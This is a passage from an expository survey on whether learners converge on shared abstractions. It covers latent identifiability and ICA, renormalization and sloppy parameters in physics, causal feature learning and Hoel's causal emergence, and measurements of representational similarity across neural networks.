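For latents, the definition must be looser, because renaming them or changing their units doesn't affect the data. A latent is identifiable if every model of the assumed kind that fits the observed distribution has the same latent, up to stated transformations. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) distinguishes two levels of recovery. In *component-wise* recovery, each learned latent is a relabelled and rescaled version of one true latent, so a gear's speed would be separated from its temperature. In *block-wise* recovery, only groups of latents match, and the latents within a group may be blended. Natural latents offer something like block-wise agreement, since they leave open how to divide the shared information into concepts.

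### Gaussian factors and rotation

Suppose a gear's speed and temperature vary independently. Measured as deviations from their averages, in suitable units, each follows a normal, or Gaussian, distribution with variance 1. Call them s1 and s2. A rival model could use two blends instead:

b1 = (s1 + s2)/√2 and b2 = (s1 − s2)/√2.

Each blend also has variance 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. For Gaussian variables like these, zero covariance implies independence, so the blends have exactly the same distribution as the originals. Any instrument reading that is a weighted sum of speed and temperature is also a weighted sum of the blends. The data therefore fit both models equally well, and the same is true of every other rotation of the two factors. Factor analysis, the method psychologists use to infer abilities from test scores, has had this problem for decades.

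Even if something rules out rotation, the scores may not determine the factor's values. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation* (Peeters, 2026) traces this problem to a review of Charles Spearman's 1927 book on general intelligence. Suppose four tests each get half their variance from one common factor and half from independent noise. The best estimate from the scores captures 80% of the factor's variance. Reversing the sign of the unpredictable remainder gives another variable that fits the model equally well but correlates at only 0.6 with the original factor. With 99 such tests, the correlation would be 0.98. Peeters shows that the indeterminacy vanishes as the number of observables goes to infinity. The hidden coin becomes a better natural latent over longer batches for the same reason.

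Rotating the factors leaves the distribution of the data unchanged only because the factors are Gaussian. Suppose s1 and s2 are independent and each equally likely to be +1 or −1. Their sum is then 2 or −2 exactly when their difference is 0, so the sum and difference are dependent, and an observer looking for independent factors can rule them out. *Independent component analysis* (ICA) uses this fact. Its main theorem assumes that the observables are x = As, where A is an unknown invertible matrix and the components of s are independent, with at most one Gaussian among them. The data then determine the components up to their order, scale and sign. Hyvärinen and colleagues credit the underlying result to work by Darmois and Skitovich in the 1950s.

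For smooth distributions and the 45-degree rotation above, the proof is short. If p1 and p2 are the densities of s1 and s2, the logarithm of the blends' joint density is

log p1((b1 + b2)/√2) + log p2((b1 − b2)/√2).

If the blends are independent, the logarithm of their joint density must be a function of b1 plus a function of b2, so its mixed second derivative must be zero. Then (log p1)″ at s1 must equal (log p2)″ at s2 for every pair of values, so both must be the same constant. The logarithms of p1 and p2 are therefore quadratic, so both densities are Gaussian.

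### The impossibility result for disentanglement

Independence is much less informative if the observables can be any smooth, invertible function of the latents. Suppose we observe people's heights and weights. If we replace each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height, the percentile is independent of height, and together the two determine the original weight. We could instead pair body mass index with the percentile of weight among people with the same index. Both pairs consist of independent variables and keep all the information, so we cannot use independence to determine which pair is the right one. Darmois published this construction in 1952.

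Machine-learning researchers nevertheless hoped that neural networks could learn *disentangled* representations, in which each latent tracks one factor, such as an object's position or colour, without labels. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is impossible for arbitrary data. For any two or more independent latents whose distribution has a density, infinitely many invertible functions leave the joint distribution unchanged while making every output depend on every input. A model that uses the outputs of one of these functions as its latents produces the same images as the original model. Training on the images alone can't distinguish the two models, so the learned representation must be entangled with respect to at least one of them.

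The theorem doesn't rule out success on real data, because the learner might favour certain solutions and the world might be structured in a way that makes those solutions more likely to succeed. The natural abstraction hypothesis is a conjecture of roughly this kind.

Locatello and colleagues also tested whether existing methods had suitable preferences. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of simple images with known factors, using six methods, six strengths of each method's penalty meant to encourage disentanglement, and 50 random seeds. On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the seed accounted for the rest. The best settings from one data set matched or beat randomly chosen settings on another only 59% of the time with the same measure of disentanglement, and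 55% of the time with a different measure.

This is evidence against a strong form of convergence, because learners with the same design and data did not reliably find the same individual factors. However, these were small networks trained on artificial images, and the scores compared each network with the known factors rather than with other networks. Locatello and colleagues recommended that future work use some form of supervision, interaction with the environment or structure in time. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) then showed in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* that deep latent-variable models can be identifiable if the latents' distribution depends on another observed variable.

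### Changing conditions and time

Another variable, such as load, can help in the Gaussian gear example. Suppose that under heavy load the variance of speed rises from 1 to 4 and that of temperature rises from 1 to 9. The covariance of b1 and b2 is then (4 − 9)/2 = −2.5, so the blends are independent only under the original load. Among weighted sums of speed and temperature, only speed and temperature are independent under both loads. If both variances had risen to 4, the rotation problem would have remained.

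In *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018) proved a nonlinear version. Their theorem assumes that the observables are a smooth, invertible function of n latents, and that these latents are independent given an observed auxiliary variable u, such as a class label, a position in time or the previous observation. This variable must also affect the latents' distributions enough that, at every point, some 2n + 1 values of u give 2n linearly independent changes in the slopes and curvatures of the latents' log-densities. Two latents therefore require at least five values of u.

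The learner is a classifier that distinguishes real pairs of x and u from pairs with u shuffled. With unlimited data, its internal features recover each latent separately, up to an invertible function of that latent alone. A percentile construction is not a counterexample to the theorem, because the same formula would have to produce independent variables for every value of u.

The variation requirement is the most demanding assumption. It excludes Gaussian latents whose means and variances change with u. These may be recovered only as an unknown linear mixture, which a second step of linear ICA can sometimes separate.

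Later results replace some assumptions with others. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) needs no auxiliary variable because it restricts how the sources mix. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Continuous-Time Latent Dynamics*, consider latents that evolve continuously under random noise. Two environments are enough to recover these latents up to order, scale and a constant shift if the rules of motion are the same in both, the noise is independent across latents, and the noise variances change by different ratios between the environments. *TRACE* (2026) uses variation across several domains to recover latents up to order and a monotonic change of scale.

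### Two views of the same thing

A second view of the same latent can also supply the missing information. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) compares this to learning a common representation of two texts in unknown languages. *Identification of Nonlinear Latent Hierarchical Models* (2023) shows that the latent shared by two sets of observables can be recovered up to an invertible transformation, which may mix its components. Separating the components requires further assumptions, such as sparsity or data from several distributions.

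*Towards Disentangled Representation Learning in Practice* (Sharma, 2024) describes a similar theorem for a common way of training image networks. The network receives two altered copies of each picture, perhaps cropped or recoloured, and learns to represent both the same way while keeping its representations as varied as possible. Factors that every alteration preserves are called *content*, and the rest are called *style*. In theory, the network learns all the content and none of the style, though it may blend different parts of the content. In tests, networks kept the object's class but tended to lose its position, hue and rotation.

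The content is the largest exact redund over the two copies, because either copy reveals it. But it is a natural latent only if the copies share no other information. If an alteration moves an object by at most a few pixels, both copies still carry information about the object's position, so the content does not mediate between them.

Sharma also reports that the same training can separate the factors if all of them vary between the two views. In simulated images, this worked even when the data severely violated the theorem's assumptions. Ordinary alterations leave some factors fixed, but natural video may be more suitable. In two video data sets, objects' positions and sizes usually changed little between frames but occasionally changed a lot. These changes are far from Gaussian, which helps rule out rotations.

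### Latents that cause one another

The methods described so far mostly assume that the latents are independent, at least under given conditions. But one latent can affect another, as when a gear's speed raises its temperature through friction. *Causal Representation Learning from Multiple Distributions* (2024) proves that, under its assumptions, if some latents cause others, no set of components is independent in every environment. A method that requires independence would therefore recover the wrong latents.

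*Causal representation learning* aims to recover both the latents and the causal arrows between them, often using interventions. A *perfect* intervention removes all the usual influences on a latent, as when a cooling system makes the gear's temperature independent of its speed. *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (2022) considers d latents that affect one another linearly and observables that are linear mixtures of them. Data from the undisturbed system and from one perfect intervention on each latent are enough to recover the latents and arrows, up to order and scale. In the worst case, all d interventions are necessary. *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (2024) extends the result to systems with more latents than observables, but then the noise must be non-Gaussian.

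Intervening on several latents at once can reduce the number of environments needed. Each environment either intervenes on a given latent or doesn't, so ten environments allow 1,024 patterns of intervention, enough in principle to give each of 1,000 latents its own. *Beyond identifiability* (2026) proves that, in its model, the number of environments needs to grow only in proportion to log d, even if the learner isn't told which latents each environment affects. The latents are again recovered up to order and scale.

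Weaker assumptions leave more ambiguity about the latents. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) allows observables to be complicated nonlinear functions of the latents, and environments to differ in more general ways. It shows that the causal arrows between latents can be recovered, but each learned latent may be a blend of the true one and certain neighbours.

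### Recovering latents and translating them

Individual latents can be recovered under these theorems because the theorems restrict what Bob may use. Suppose the observables are X1 = s1 + s2 and X2 = s1 − s2, where each source is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. Linear ICA recovers both sources, up to order and sign. Without such a restriction, Bob could use a single latent that records whether the sources match. If they match, X2 is 0 and X1 is 2 or −2 at random. If they differ, X1 is 0 and X2 is 2 or −2 at random. Bob's latent is an exact natural latent because it explains all the dependence between X1 and X2 and can be determined from either observable, but it carries no information about s1.

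ICA excludes Bob's model because the model isn't a linear mixture of two independent sources. If Alice knows that Bob uses such a mixture, she can count on finding s1 in his model. Otherwise, she can count only on whether the sources match. Identifiability theorems show how much can be gained by adding the kind of constraints that Wentworth and Lorell set aside.

In ICA, the observables together must determine the sources, while a natural latent must be recoverable from each observable alone, so a latent can be identifiable without being redundant. A natural latent also doesn't have to consist of independent components or resemble the process that produced the data.

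The approaches could still work together. If every patch of a gear reveals the gear's speed and temperature, and the two explain everything the patches share, the pair is a natural latent, but either agent may blend the two. Suppose both agents also model the pair as two factors that are independent under every load. If any blend must be linear, two loads that change the variances by different ratios make the agents agree on each factor separately, up to order and scale. If the blend can be any smooth, invertible function, the nonlinear theorem needs at least five loads that change the factors' distributions in enough different ways, and each factor is then fixed only up to an invertible function of itself. Either result would fill the largest gap in the theory of natural latents, but both require an assumption about the inside of Bob's model, which the translation theorem was designed to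 avoid.

### Whether real data meet the assumptions

There is little direct evidence that real data satisfy the stronger assumptions. An image doesn't show all of a partly hidden object, so the map from latents to pixels is often not invertible. The variation requirement is also hard to check, because it concerns the distributions of unobserved latents.

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Morioka (2023) write in *Nonlinear independent component analysis for principled disentanglement in unsupervised deep learning* that the usefulness of nonlinear ICA for real data is "still largely to be explored". In one application, researchers learned features from unlabelled brain recordings of 652 people and used them to tell when 24 other people were meditating. The features worked better than those from linear ICA, but this doesn't show that they are the brain's true sources, which are unknown.

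Another problem, noted in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026), is that the main guarantees based on auxiliary variables hold only as the amount of data goes to infinity and don't establish how much data is enough.

Researchers have begun to apply identifiability results to AI systems. *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) uses one to look for concepts in language models. Under the theorem, latents can be recovered up to order and separate rescaling if the connections between them are sparse. Applying it to a language model means assuming this sparsity for the internal concepts that researchers are still trying to find.

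## Macroscopic variables in physics and in causal models

Physicists often know the microscopic rules of the systems they study, so they can work out which information remains at larger scales, whereas nobody knows the true latents behind images or text.

A gas is the standard example. Four litres of air contain about 10²³ molecules, and a complete classical description needs six numbers for each, three for its position and three for its velocity. But predicting the pressure requires only the volume, temperature and amount of gas.

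### Why a few numbers are enough for a gas

Collisions quickly make the details useless for prediction. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth gives the example of billiard balls, where each collision roughly doubles any error in a ball's direction. Thirty collisions multiply an error by about a billion. A molecule in ordinary air collides about seven billion times a second, so even if errors only doubled each time, an observer who knew its direction to one part in a billion would lose track of it in about four billionths of a second. Under deterministic laws, different starting states can still lead to different later states, so the details remain in the world, but in patterns too fine for the observer's instruments to measure.

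Collisions conserve energy, momentum and matter, and only pass energy and momentum from one molecule to another. If one side of a box is hotter than the other, the extra energy has to cross the box before the difference disappears. It moves in a random walk from collision to collision, so going twice as far takes about four times as long. In still air, a temperature difference across 10 centimetres takes about a minute to fade, hundreds of billions of times longer than the interval between a molecule's collisions.

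Physicists call this gap a *separation of timescales*. The slow quantities, called *hydrodynamic variables*, are the densities of mass, energy and momentum at each place. Momentum has three components, so describing a moving gas takes five numbers for each small region. Once the gas in a closed box has settled, the densities are the same everywhere and a few totals describe the gas. Describing the air in a draughty room takes many more numbers, though still far fewer than listing its molecules would.

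The telephone theorem does not determine how many quantities survive or how long the others last. For a gas, the conservation laws identify the few quantities that survive, and the rate of spreading shows how long each quantity lasts. A real box leaks heat through its walls, but its temperature remains useful as long as the leak is slow compared with the process the observer wants to predict.

Solids have short summaries for a different reason. The forces between the atoms hold them in place relative to one another, so they move together. Wentworth points out that six numbers give the position and orientation of a water bottle, and a movable lid adds at most six more.

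### One step of renormalization

*Renormalization* is a method for working out how a model's parameters change when one describes the same system more coarsely. The usual example is the Ising model of a magnet, a grid of *spins* that each point up (+1) or down (−1). The probability of an arrangement is proportional to

exp(K Σ sᵢsⱼ + h Σ sᵢ),

where the first sum runs over neighbouring pairs. K is the strength of the neighbours' tendency to align, relative to the temperature, and h represents an outside magnetic field. With no field, a hot magnet is a disordered mixture of up and down, while in a cold one most spins point the same way. Between the two lies the *critical temperature*, at which patches of aligned spins occur in every size.

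In one step, we divide the grid into three-by-three blocks and replace each block with a single spin that points the way most of its nine spins do. We then treat these block spins as a new grid and find the parameters that would produce their probabilities. *The Autodidactic Universe* (2021) explains that the new model generally contains every kind of interaction that the symmetry of the problem allows. Even if only neighbouring spins interacted at first, block spins may also interact with more distant blocks or in groups of four.

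Suppose the magnet is slightly too hot to be critical, and its largest aligned patches are about 81 spins wide. After one step they are 27 block spins wide, as in a hotter magnet, so the system has moved further from the critical temperature. A weak field grows too, because the majority vote combines nine small biases. Even if the spins were independent, a 51% chance of each pointing up would become a 52.5% chance for the block. Most other details of the interactions fade, because they mainly affect arrangements inside a block, which the vote discards. The table gives the approximate changes near the critical temperature of the two-dimensional model.

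| Parameter | After one step | After four steps |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the critical temperature | × 3 | × 81 |
| Magnetic field | × 7.8 | × 3,800 |
| Slowest-fading of the other combinations | ÷ 9 | ÷ 6,600 |

Physicists call the growing parameters *relevant* and the shrinking ones *irrelevant*. Two magnets with different microscopic interactions but the same relevant parameters have nearly the same block-spin model after a few steps, so they behave alike at large scales. This similarity, called *universality*, extends beyond magnets. Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013), in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, note that the same statistics describe fluctuations in density where a liquid and its vapour become indistinguishable, and in composition where two liquids begin to mix. In three dimensions, the magnetization of an Ising magnet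 and the difference in density between a liquid and its vapour both shrink by about 20% each time the distance to the critical temperature halves.

Microscopic details don't affect the pattern of large-scale behaviour, but they do affect the critical temperature, which differs from one material to another. An engineer who needs to know the temperature at which a particular magnet will fail can't ignore them.

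### Choosing coarse variables by information

The majority vote is a summary chosen by hand. A block could instead be summarized by whether its number of up spins is odd, which would be just as short but nearly useless. *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group* (2017) proposes choosing the summary that has the most mutual information with the block's surroundings. This rule resembles the information bottleneck, with the surroundings as the variable to predict.

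If each spin in a row matches its neighbour 90% of the time, and we can keep only one bit about a two-spin block to predict the next spin on the right, the best choice is the block's right-hand spin. It gives 0.53 bits about that next spin, while the left-hand one gives 0.32 and whether the two match gives none. For a one-dimensional Ising model, the 2017 paper shows that its rule coincides with *decimation*, the standard procedure of keeping some spins, such as every second one, and dropping the rest.

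A good summary should also keep the coarse model simple. *Optimal Renormalization Group Transformation from Information Theory* (2018) notes that the method becomes unworkable if every step adds new kinds of interaction. In one-dimensional systems where only neighbours interact, a summary that captures all the available information avoids this, because the coarse variables also interact only with their neighbours.

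*Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation* (2021) describes a faster algorithm that uses neural networks to find the best summaries. The paper uses these summaries to extract the relevant quantities and the *order parameters*, which are quantities, such as the overall magnetization of a magnet, that physicists use to tell phases apart. This is good evidence for abstractability in these systems. It is also some evidence for human-compatibility, since the rule is defined only in terms of information and still leads to the physicists' variables. But people chose the systems and supplied the division into spins and blocks, and concepts that took physicists decades to develop aren't typical of everyday thought.

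### Models with few effective parameters

Machta and colleagues asked how many of a model's parameters an observer could infer from its behaviour. In one of their models, particles hop along a line. Seven parameters give the probabilities that a particle stays where it is or moves to one of the six nearest sites. After one step, an observer can measure all seven equally well. After several steps, three combinations of the parameters largely determine the model's behaviour: the rate at which particles appear or disappear, their average drift, and the diffusion constant, which sets how fast they spread.

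The other four combinations describe finer features of the spread, such as its asymmetry and the weight of its tails. One measure of tail weight is *excess kurtosis*, which is zero for a normal distribution. If all seven moves are equally likely, excess kurtosis is −1.25 after one hop and −0.0125 after 100. Someone watching particles diffuse through water therefore can't infer the angle between the bonds of a water molecule, and doesn't need it to predict how the particles will spread.

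To compare the parameters, Machta and colleagues used the *Fisher information matrix*, which measures how much a small change in each combination of parameters alters the model's predictions. They call combinations with large effects *stiff* and those with small effects *sloppy*. They also studied an Ising model with 13 parameters on a 64-by-64 grid at its critical temperature. As they observed fewer of the spins, the effects of temperature and field remained almost as easy to detect, while those of the other combinations became much harder to detect. *Information geometry of multiparameter models* (Quinn and Abbott, 2021) also connects stiff combinations with relevant parameters and sloppy ones with irrelevant parameters.

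The same pattern appears in models of radioactive decay and of a signalling pathway in cells. Machta and colleagues found that the least important combinations they plotted would take about ten billion times as much data to measure as the most important one. Transtrum, Machta and colleagues suggest that this pattern is why people can understand a complex world at all (*Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond*, 2015).

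There are two reasons to be careful with that suggestion. First, the hierarchy depends on what the observer measures. Neither the hopping model nor the Ising model is sloppy at the microscopic scale, and Machta and colleagues expect no hierarchy in experiments designed to measure one parameter at a time. Second, the result concerns a system's rules, while abstractability concerns its state. A diffusion constant describes how ink spreads in water, but not where the ink is now. A system could obey a law with three parameters and still need a million numbers to describe its present state.

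### Beyond gases and magnets

These results support abstractability for gases, diffusing particles and magnets. *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, a Topos Institute slide deck, discusses the gas law, then pencils, trees and apples, and argues that short summaries must be common for science to work as it does. This claim is plausible, but the physical arguments don't apply to most everyday concepts.

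A chair's position and orientation can be described with six numbers because the chair is rigid. A log is rigid too, so rigidity doesn't explain why people have a concept that includes armchairs and stools but leaves out most logs. A dog keeps its form for years by using energy to repair itself, even as food and breath replace much of its matter, whereas a gas in a closed box settles into equilibrium. Two contracts may differ only by the word "not", a tiny difference in ink that may decide who owes the money. Whether either contract binds anyone depends on courts and customs far from the paper.

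In such cases, what matters about an object is often what it causes or allows people to do.

### Merging states that have the same effects

Krzysztof Chalupka, Frederick Eberhardt and Pietro Perona developed *causal feature learning* to find high-level causes in detailed data. Their basic rule is to put two microstates in the same group if setting the system to either one gives the same probabilities for the effect. In symbols, x and x′ belong together when

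P(Y | do(x)) = P(Y | do(x′)).

Here do(x) means that an experimenter sets the state to x rather than observing it. The resulting groups are the values of a *causal macrovariable*.

Grouping microstates by what they predict when observed can give different groups from grouping them by what they cause when set. A low barometer reading predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one. Someone predicting the weather should keep "low" and "high" readings apart, while someone looking for the causes of storms should merge them. Chalupka, Eberhardt and Perona proved that, apart from rare coincidences, the causal groups can be formed by merging the predictive ones. A researcher can therefore group the microstates by what they predict and then do one experiment per group, instead of one per microstate.

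Merging states with different effects creates an ambiguous cause. Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines gave the example of total cholesterol, which combines two kinds of particle with different effects on heart disease. A treatment that raises the total could do harm or good, depending on which kind it raises. No experiment could establish the effect of total cholesterol without also fixing the proportion of each kind.

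The right way to group causes depends on the effect being predicted. A goalkeeper who only has to dive left or right can group penalty kicks into two kinds. Predicting exactly where the ball will cross the line requires much more detail about the kick. This fits the *useful* version of the natural abstraction hypothesis better than the *unique* one, because learners who care about different effects have reason to divide the same causes differently.

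A whole causal model can also be an abstraction of a more detailed one. The main condition is *consistency*. Intervening in the detailed model, running it, and then summarizing the result should give the same answer as summarizing the intervention first and then running the coarse model. A gas meets this condition well. We get the same final temperature whether we add energy to all its molecules and then average, or add the same amount to the gas's total energy.

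A machine with three states shows how consistency can fail. State 1 always leads to state 2, state 2 always leads to state 3, and state 3 never changes. Suppose we merge states 1 and 2 into A and treat them as equally likely. The coarse model then has a 50% chance of staying in A at each step, which is correct for the first step. It gives a 25% chance of still being in A after two steps, but the real chance is zero, because a machine still in A after one step must be in state 2 and will move to state 3 next.

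### Hoel's causal emergence

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has made a stronger claim, that a coarse description can contain more causal information than the detailed one beneath it. He calls this *causal emergence*. His original measure, set out by Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, is *effective information*, or EI. An imagined experimenter puts the system into each of its n states with equal probability, and EI is the mutual information between the chosen state and the next one:

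EI = H(next state) − average over s of H(next state | do(s)).

Suppose a system has four states. The first three each lead to any of those three with equal probability, and the fourth always leads to itself. If the experimenter starts the system in a random state, each of the four is equally likely to come next, so the first term is 2 bits. The first three states each leave log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits of uncertainty about what comes next and the fourth leaves none, so the average is 1.19 bits. EI is therefore 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

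In the coarse description, the first three states are merged into A and the fourth is called B. Each always leads to itself. If the experimenter chooses A and B with equal probability, EI is 1 bit, a gain of 0.19. In Hoel's own example, seven states mix in this way and an eighth stays put, so merging the seven raises EI from 0.54 bits to 1. As more states join the mixture, the detailed EI falls towards zero, while the coarse EI remains 1.

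Merging states can increase EI because EI is the product of two factors. One is log₂ n, the most information a system with n states could carry. The other is *effectiveness*, which is high when each state reliably leads to a next state that no other state leads to. In the four-state system, merging lowers log₂ n from 2 to 1 but raises effectiveness from 0.41 to 1.

In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that the gain comes from changing the experiment. Choosing the four states equally often means choosing A three times as often as B, while choosing A and B equally often means choosing the fourth state three times as often as each of the others. The gain disappears if we use the same experiment at both levels. The table gives the information in bits.

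| How the experimenter chooses | Four states | A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four states equally often | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| A and B equally often | 1 | 1 |

Hoel compares the top left with the bottom right. In general, when both levels use the same experiment, the coarse description can't carry more information than the detailed one, because the detailed state determines the coarse one.

Hoel replied in *a primer on causal emergence* that using the same experiment would make the strength of coarse causes depend on the number of microscopic states behind them. To measure how strongly a light switch controls a bulb, for example, one would have to count the arrangements of atoms that correspond to "up" and "down". This is a good reason for an experimenter to try both positions equally often, but it does not show that the coarse description contains information the detailed one lacks, because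 the detailed description also carries 1 bit in that experiment. Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, similarly concludes that EI supports only an epistemic kind of emergence, which concerns what an investigator can learn.

Another criticism is that maximizing EI can merge states with quite different effects. Suppose state 1 has a 5% chance of leading to state 3, and state 2 has a 35% chance. Otherwise, both lead to state 1 or 2 with equal probability, and state 3 never changes. Merging states 1 and 2 raises EI from 0.59 to 0.61 bits, so Hoel's method merges them. The coarse model then gives both a 20% chance of leading to state 3, which is four times the true figure for state 1 and little more than half the true figure for state 2. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) notes that the original theory doesn't penalize errors of this kind, and that later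 work requires the coarse states to predict the detailed ones to a set accuracy.

EI is also only one possible measure of causation. In the primer, Hoel grants that nobody has proved any such measure uniquely correct. *Emergence* (2025) describes an alternative from Fernando Rosas and colleagues that doesn't require fixing a coarse-graining in advance. Hoel objects that it relies on mutual information in observed data. If a component copies its input, its output depends on the input just as strongly whether the input varies often or hardly at all, but the mutual information is much lower when the input hardly varies.

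### The revised theory

In *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025), which also appeared in a journal as *Quantifying emergent complexity* (2026), Hoel accepts that the original theory relied too heavily on the uniform distribution and picked out only one scale for each system. The revised version drops the factor log₂ n and uses effectiveness alone, which raises the four-state system's score from 0.41 to 1. Hoel still recommends choosing states uniformly, but reports that gains can also appear when both levels use the distribution observed in the system.

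His example has eight states in two groups of four. If each state is equally likely to lead to any member of its own group, EI is 1 bit for both the eight states and the two groups, so there is no emergence under the old theory. The new score rises from 1/3 for the states to 1 for the groups. Aaronson's objection doesn't apply here, because the groups are the same size and a uniform choice of states is also a uniform choice of groups.

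But the amount of information is 1 bit in both models. The score rises because that bit is divided by a maximum of 3 bits for the states and only 1 bit for the groups. Hoel interprets the rise as stronger causation, since a group fully determines the next group while a state leaves four possibilities for the next state. A sceptic can answer that the coarse model is more reliable only because it predicts less detail.

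Causal emergence may not exist at the most basic level of physics. If every state leads to exactly one next state and no two states lead to the same one, the score is already at its maximum, so no grouping could improve it. The laws for the whole universe may be like this. Hoel responds that a causal model needs someone outside it who could intervene, which is impossible for a model of everything, and that almost all the models scientists use contain noise or shared effects.

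The natural abstraction hypothesis requires only that a few groupings be much better than the rest. *Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) gives examples, extending the revised theory to every possible grouping of a system's states. In one system with six states, the score is 0.63 before any merging. A good pairing of the states raises it to 0.84, while a poor grouping with the same number of groups lowers it to 0.13. Another system has five states: one that the system leaves, two that it cycles between and two where it ends up. Of the 52 possible groupings, only five improve on every more detailed grouping beneath them, and the intuitive division into source, cycle and ends gives the largest improvement.

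The number of groupings grows quickly, reaching 4,140 for eight states, so larger systems require shortcuts. Jansma and Hoel also assume that the microstates and all their transition probabilities are known in advance. A learner has to work these out from experience and may never represent the microstates.

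## Experiments on whether neural networks learn the same representations

Neural networks are convenient learners to study because researchers can record all the activity inside them. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, networks that learn separately about the same world should represent it in similar ways. Researchers can test this by giving two networks the same inputs and comparing the resulting activity.

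At each layer, a network turns an input into a list of numbers, which is its *representation* of that input. Lists from two networks are hard to compare number by number, because they may differ in length and the fifth number in one need not correspond to the fifth in the other. Most methods therefore compare relationships between inputs, such as whether both networks represent a cat photo as more similar to a dog photo than to a bus photo.

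### Three ways to measure similarity

*Centred kernel alignment*, or CKA, compares all the pairwise relationships at once. Let X and Y be tables of the two networks' representations, with one row per input, after subtracting each column's average. Then

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1, and it doesn't change if one rotates a representation or multiplies all of it by a constant.

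CKA gives most weight to the properties that vary most in the representation, so it may barely distinguish a network that encodes a property faintly from one that doesn't encode it at all. Suppose four objects combine two shapes with two colours, and one network records both properties at the same scale. If a second network records shape at that scale but colour at a tenth of it, the CKA between the two networks is 0.714. If the second network ignores colour, the CKA is 0.707.

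*Mutual nearest neighbours* is a simpler measure. For each input, it finds the k closest inputs in each network and calculates the fraction that the two networks share, then averages this fraction over all n inputs. Unrelated networks would score k/(n − 1) on average. The measure ignores how far away the neighbours are and how each network arranges inputs that are not close together.

*Stitching* tests whether one network can use another's representation. Researchers connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small extra layer, train only that layer, and see how well the combination performs. A more flexible extra layer can translate between less similar representations, so success with one is weaker evidence that the two networks learned similar representations.

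### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that networks with different architectures, objectives and kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Here the shadows are images and sentences, and the networks supposedly recover the world that produced them.

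Some of their evidence came from earlier stitching experiments. In 2015, Lenc and Vedaldi joined a network that recognised objects to one that recognised scenes, and the combined network still performed well. Early layers were more interchangeable than later ones. Moschella and colleagues later combined an encoder for English with a decoder for French without training a connecting layer.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models on photographs of places. Models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks shared more nearest neighbours with one another than weak models did. They also compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. They gave the pictures to the vision model and the captions to the language model, then measured how much the two models' nearest neighbours overlapped. The overlap with vision models was greater for language models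 that were better at predicting text.

The highest score was 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether this was strong alignment with some noise or weak alignment. A later replication used ten neighbours and 1,024 pairs, and with those settings unrelated models would score about 0.01. The best pair therefore shared about 1.6 neighbours in ten, compared with 0.1 by chance. This is clear evidence of a relationship, but the models disagreed about more than four-fifths of the neighbours.

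Some of the disagreement comes from the captions, which omit most of what a picture shows. More detailed captions raised the alignment. Huh and colleagues accept that two models can't converge on information that only one receives, such as the statement "I believe in the freedom of speech", which no picture conveys.

Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so broad training leaves less room for networks to differ. Larger networks are more likely to reach the best representation, if there is one. Networks also tend to learn simple solutions, perhaps more strongly as they grow. The first cause implies that specialised systems might not converge, which they accept. A network that only predicts protein structures may have little in common with one that only keeps a car in its lane.

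They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world made of discrete events. A *contrastive* learner trains by distinguishing observations that occurred close together in time from observations paired at random. With enough data, the similarity it assigns to observations a and b is, up to a constant,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))],

which is their *pointwise mutual information*. If thunder and lightning occur together ten times as often as they would by chance, this is log 10. Now suppose that every event has exactly one image and exactly one caption. Captions then occur together exactly as often as the corresponding images do, so learners that see only captions and learners that see only images arrive at the same similarities.

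In this world, the event is an exact natural latent over the image and the caption, because either one determines the event and nothing else connects the two. Real captions are incomplete and noisy, so the argument can hold only approximately. Huh and colleagues did find one encouraging case, in which colours had roughly the same arrangement whether it was derived from images, text or human judgements of similarity.

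### What survives better measurement

Similarity scores can rise as networks grow even if the networks have nothing in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identified two reasons, width and depth. Width is the number of values in each representation. If two networks produced independent random numbers, with d values for each of n inputs, their CKA would be about d/(d + n), which is 0.5 when d equals n and 0.89 when d is eight times n, the highest ratio in the paper's experiments. Depth matters because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to get a high score by luck.

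Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions so they no longer matched the pictures. They recomputed the best match for each shuffle and counted only similarity above the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this lowered the correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between capability and mutual nearest-neighbour similarity stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. The correction does not overturn the main 2024 result, which used nearest neighbours.

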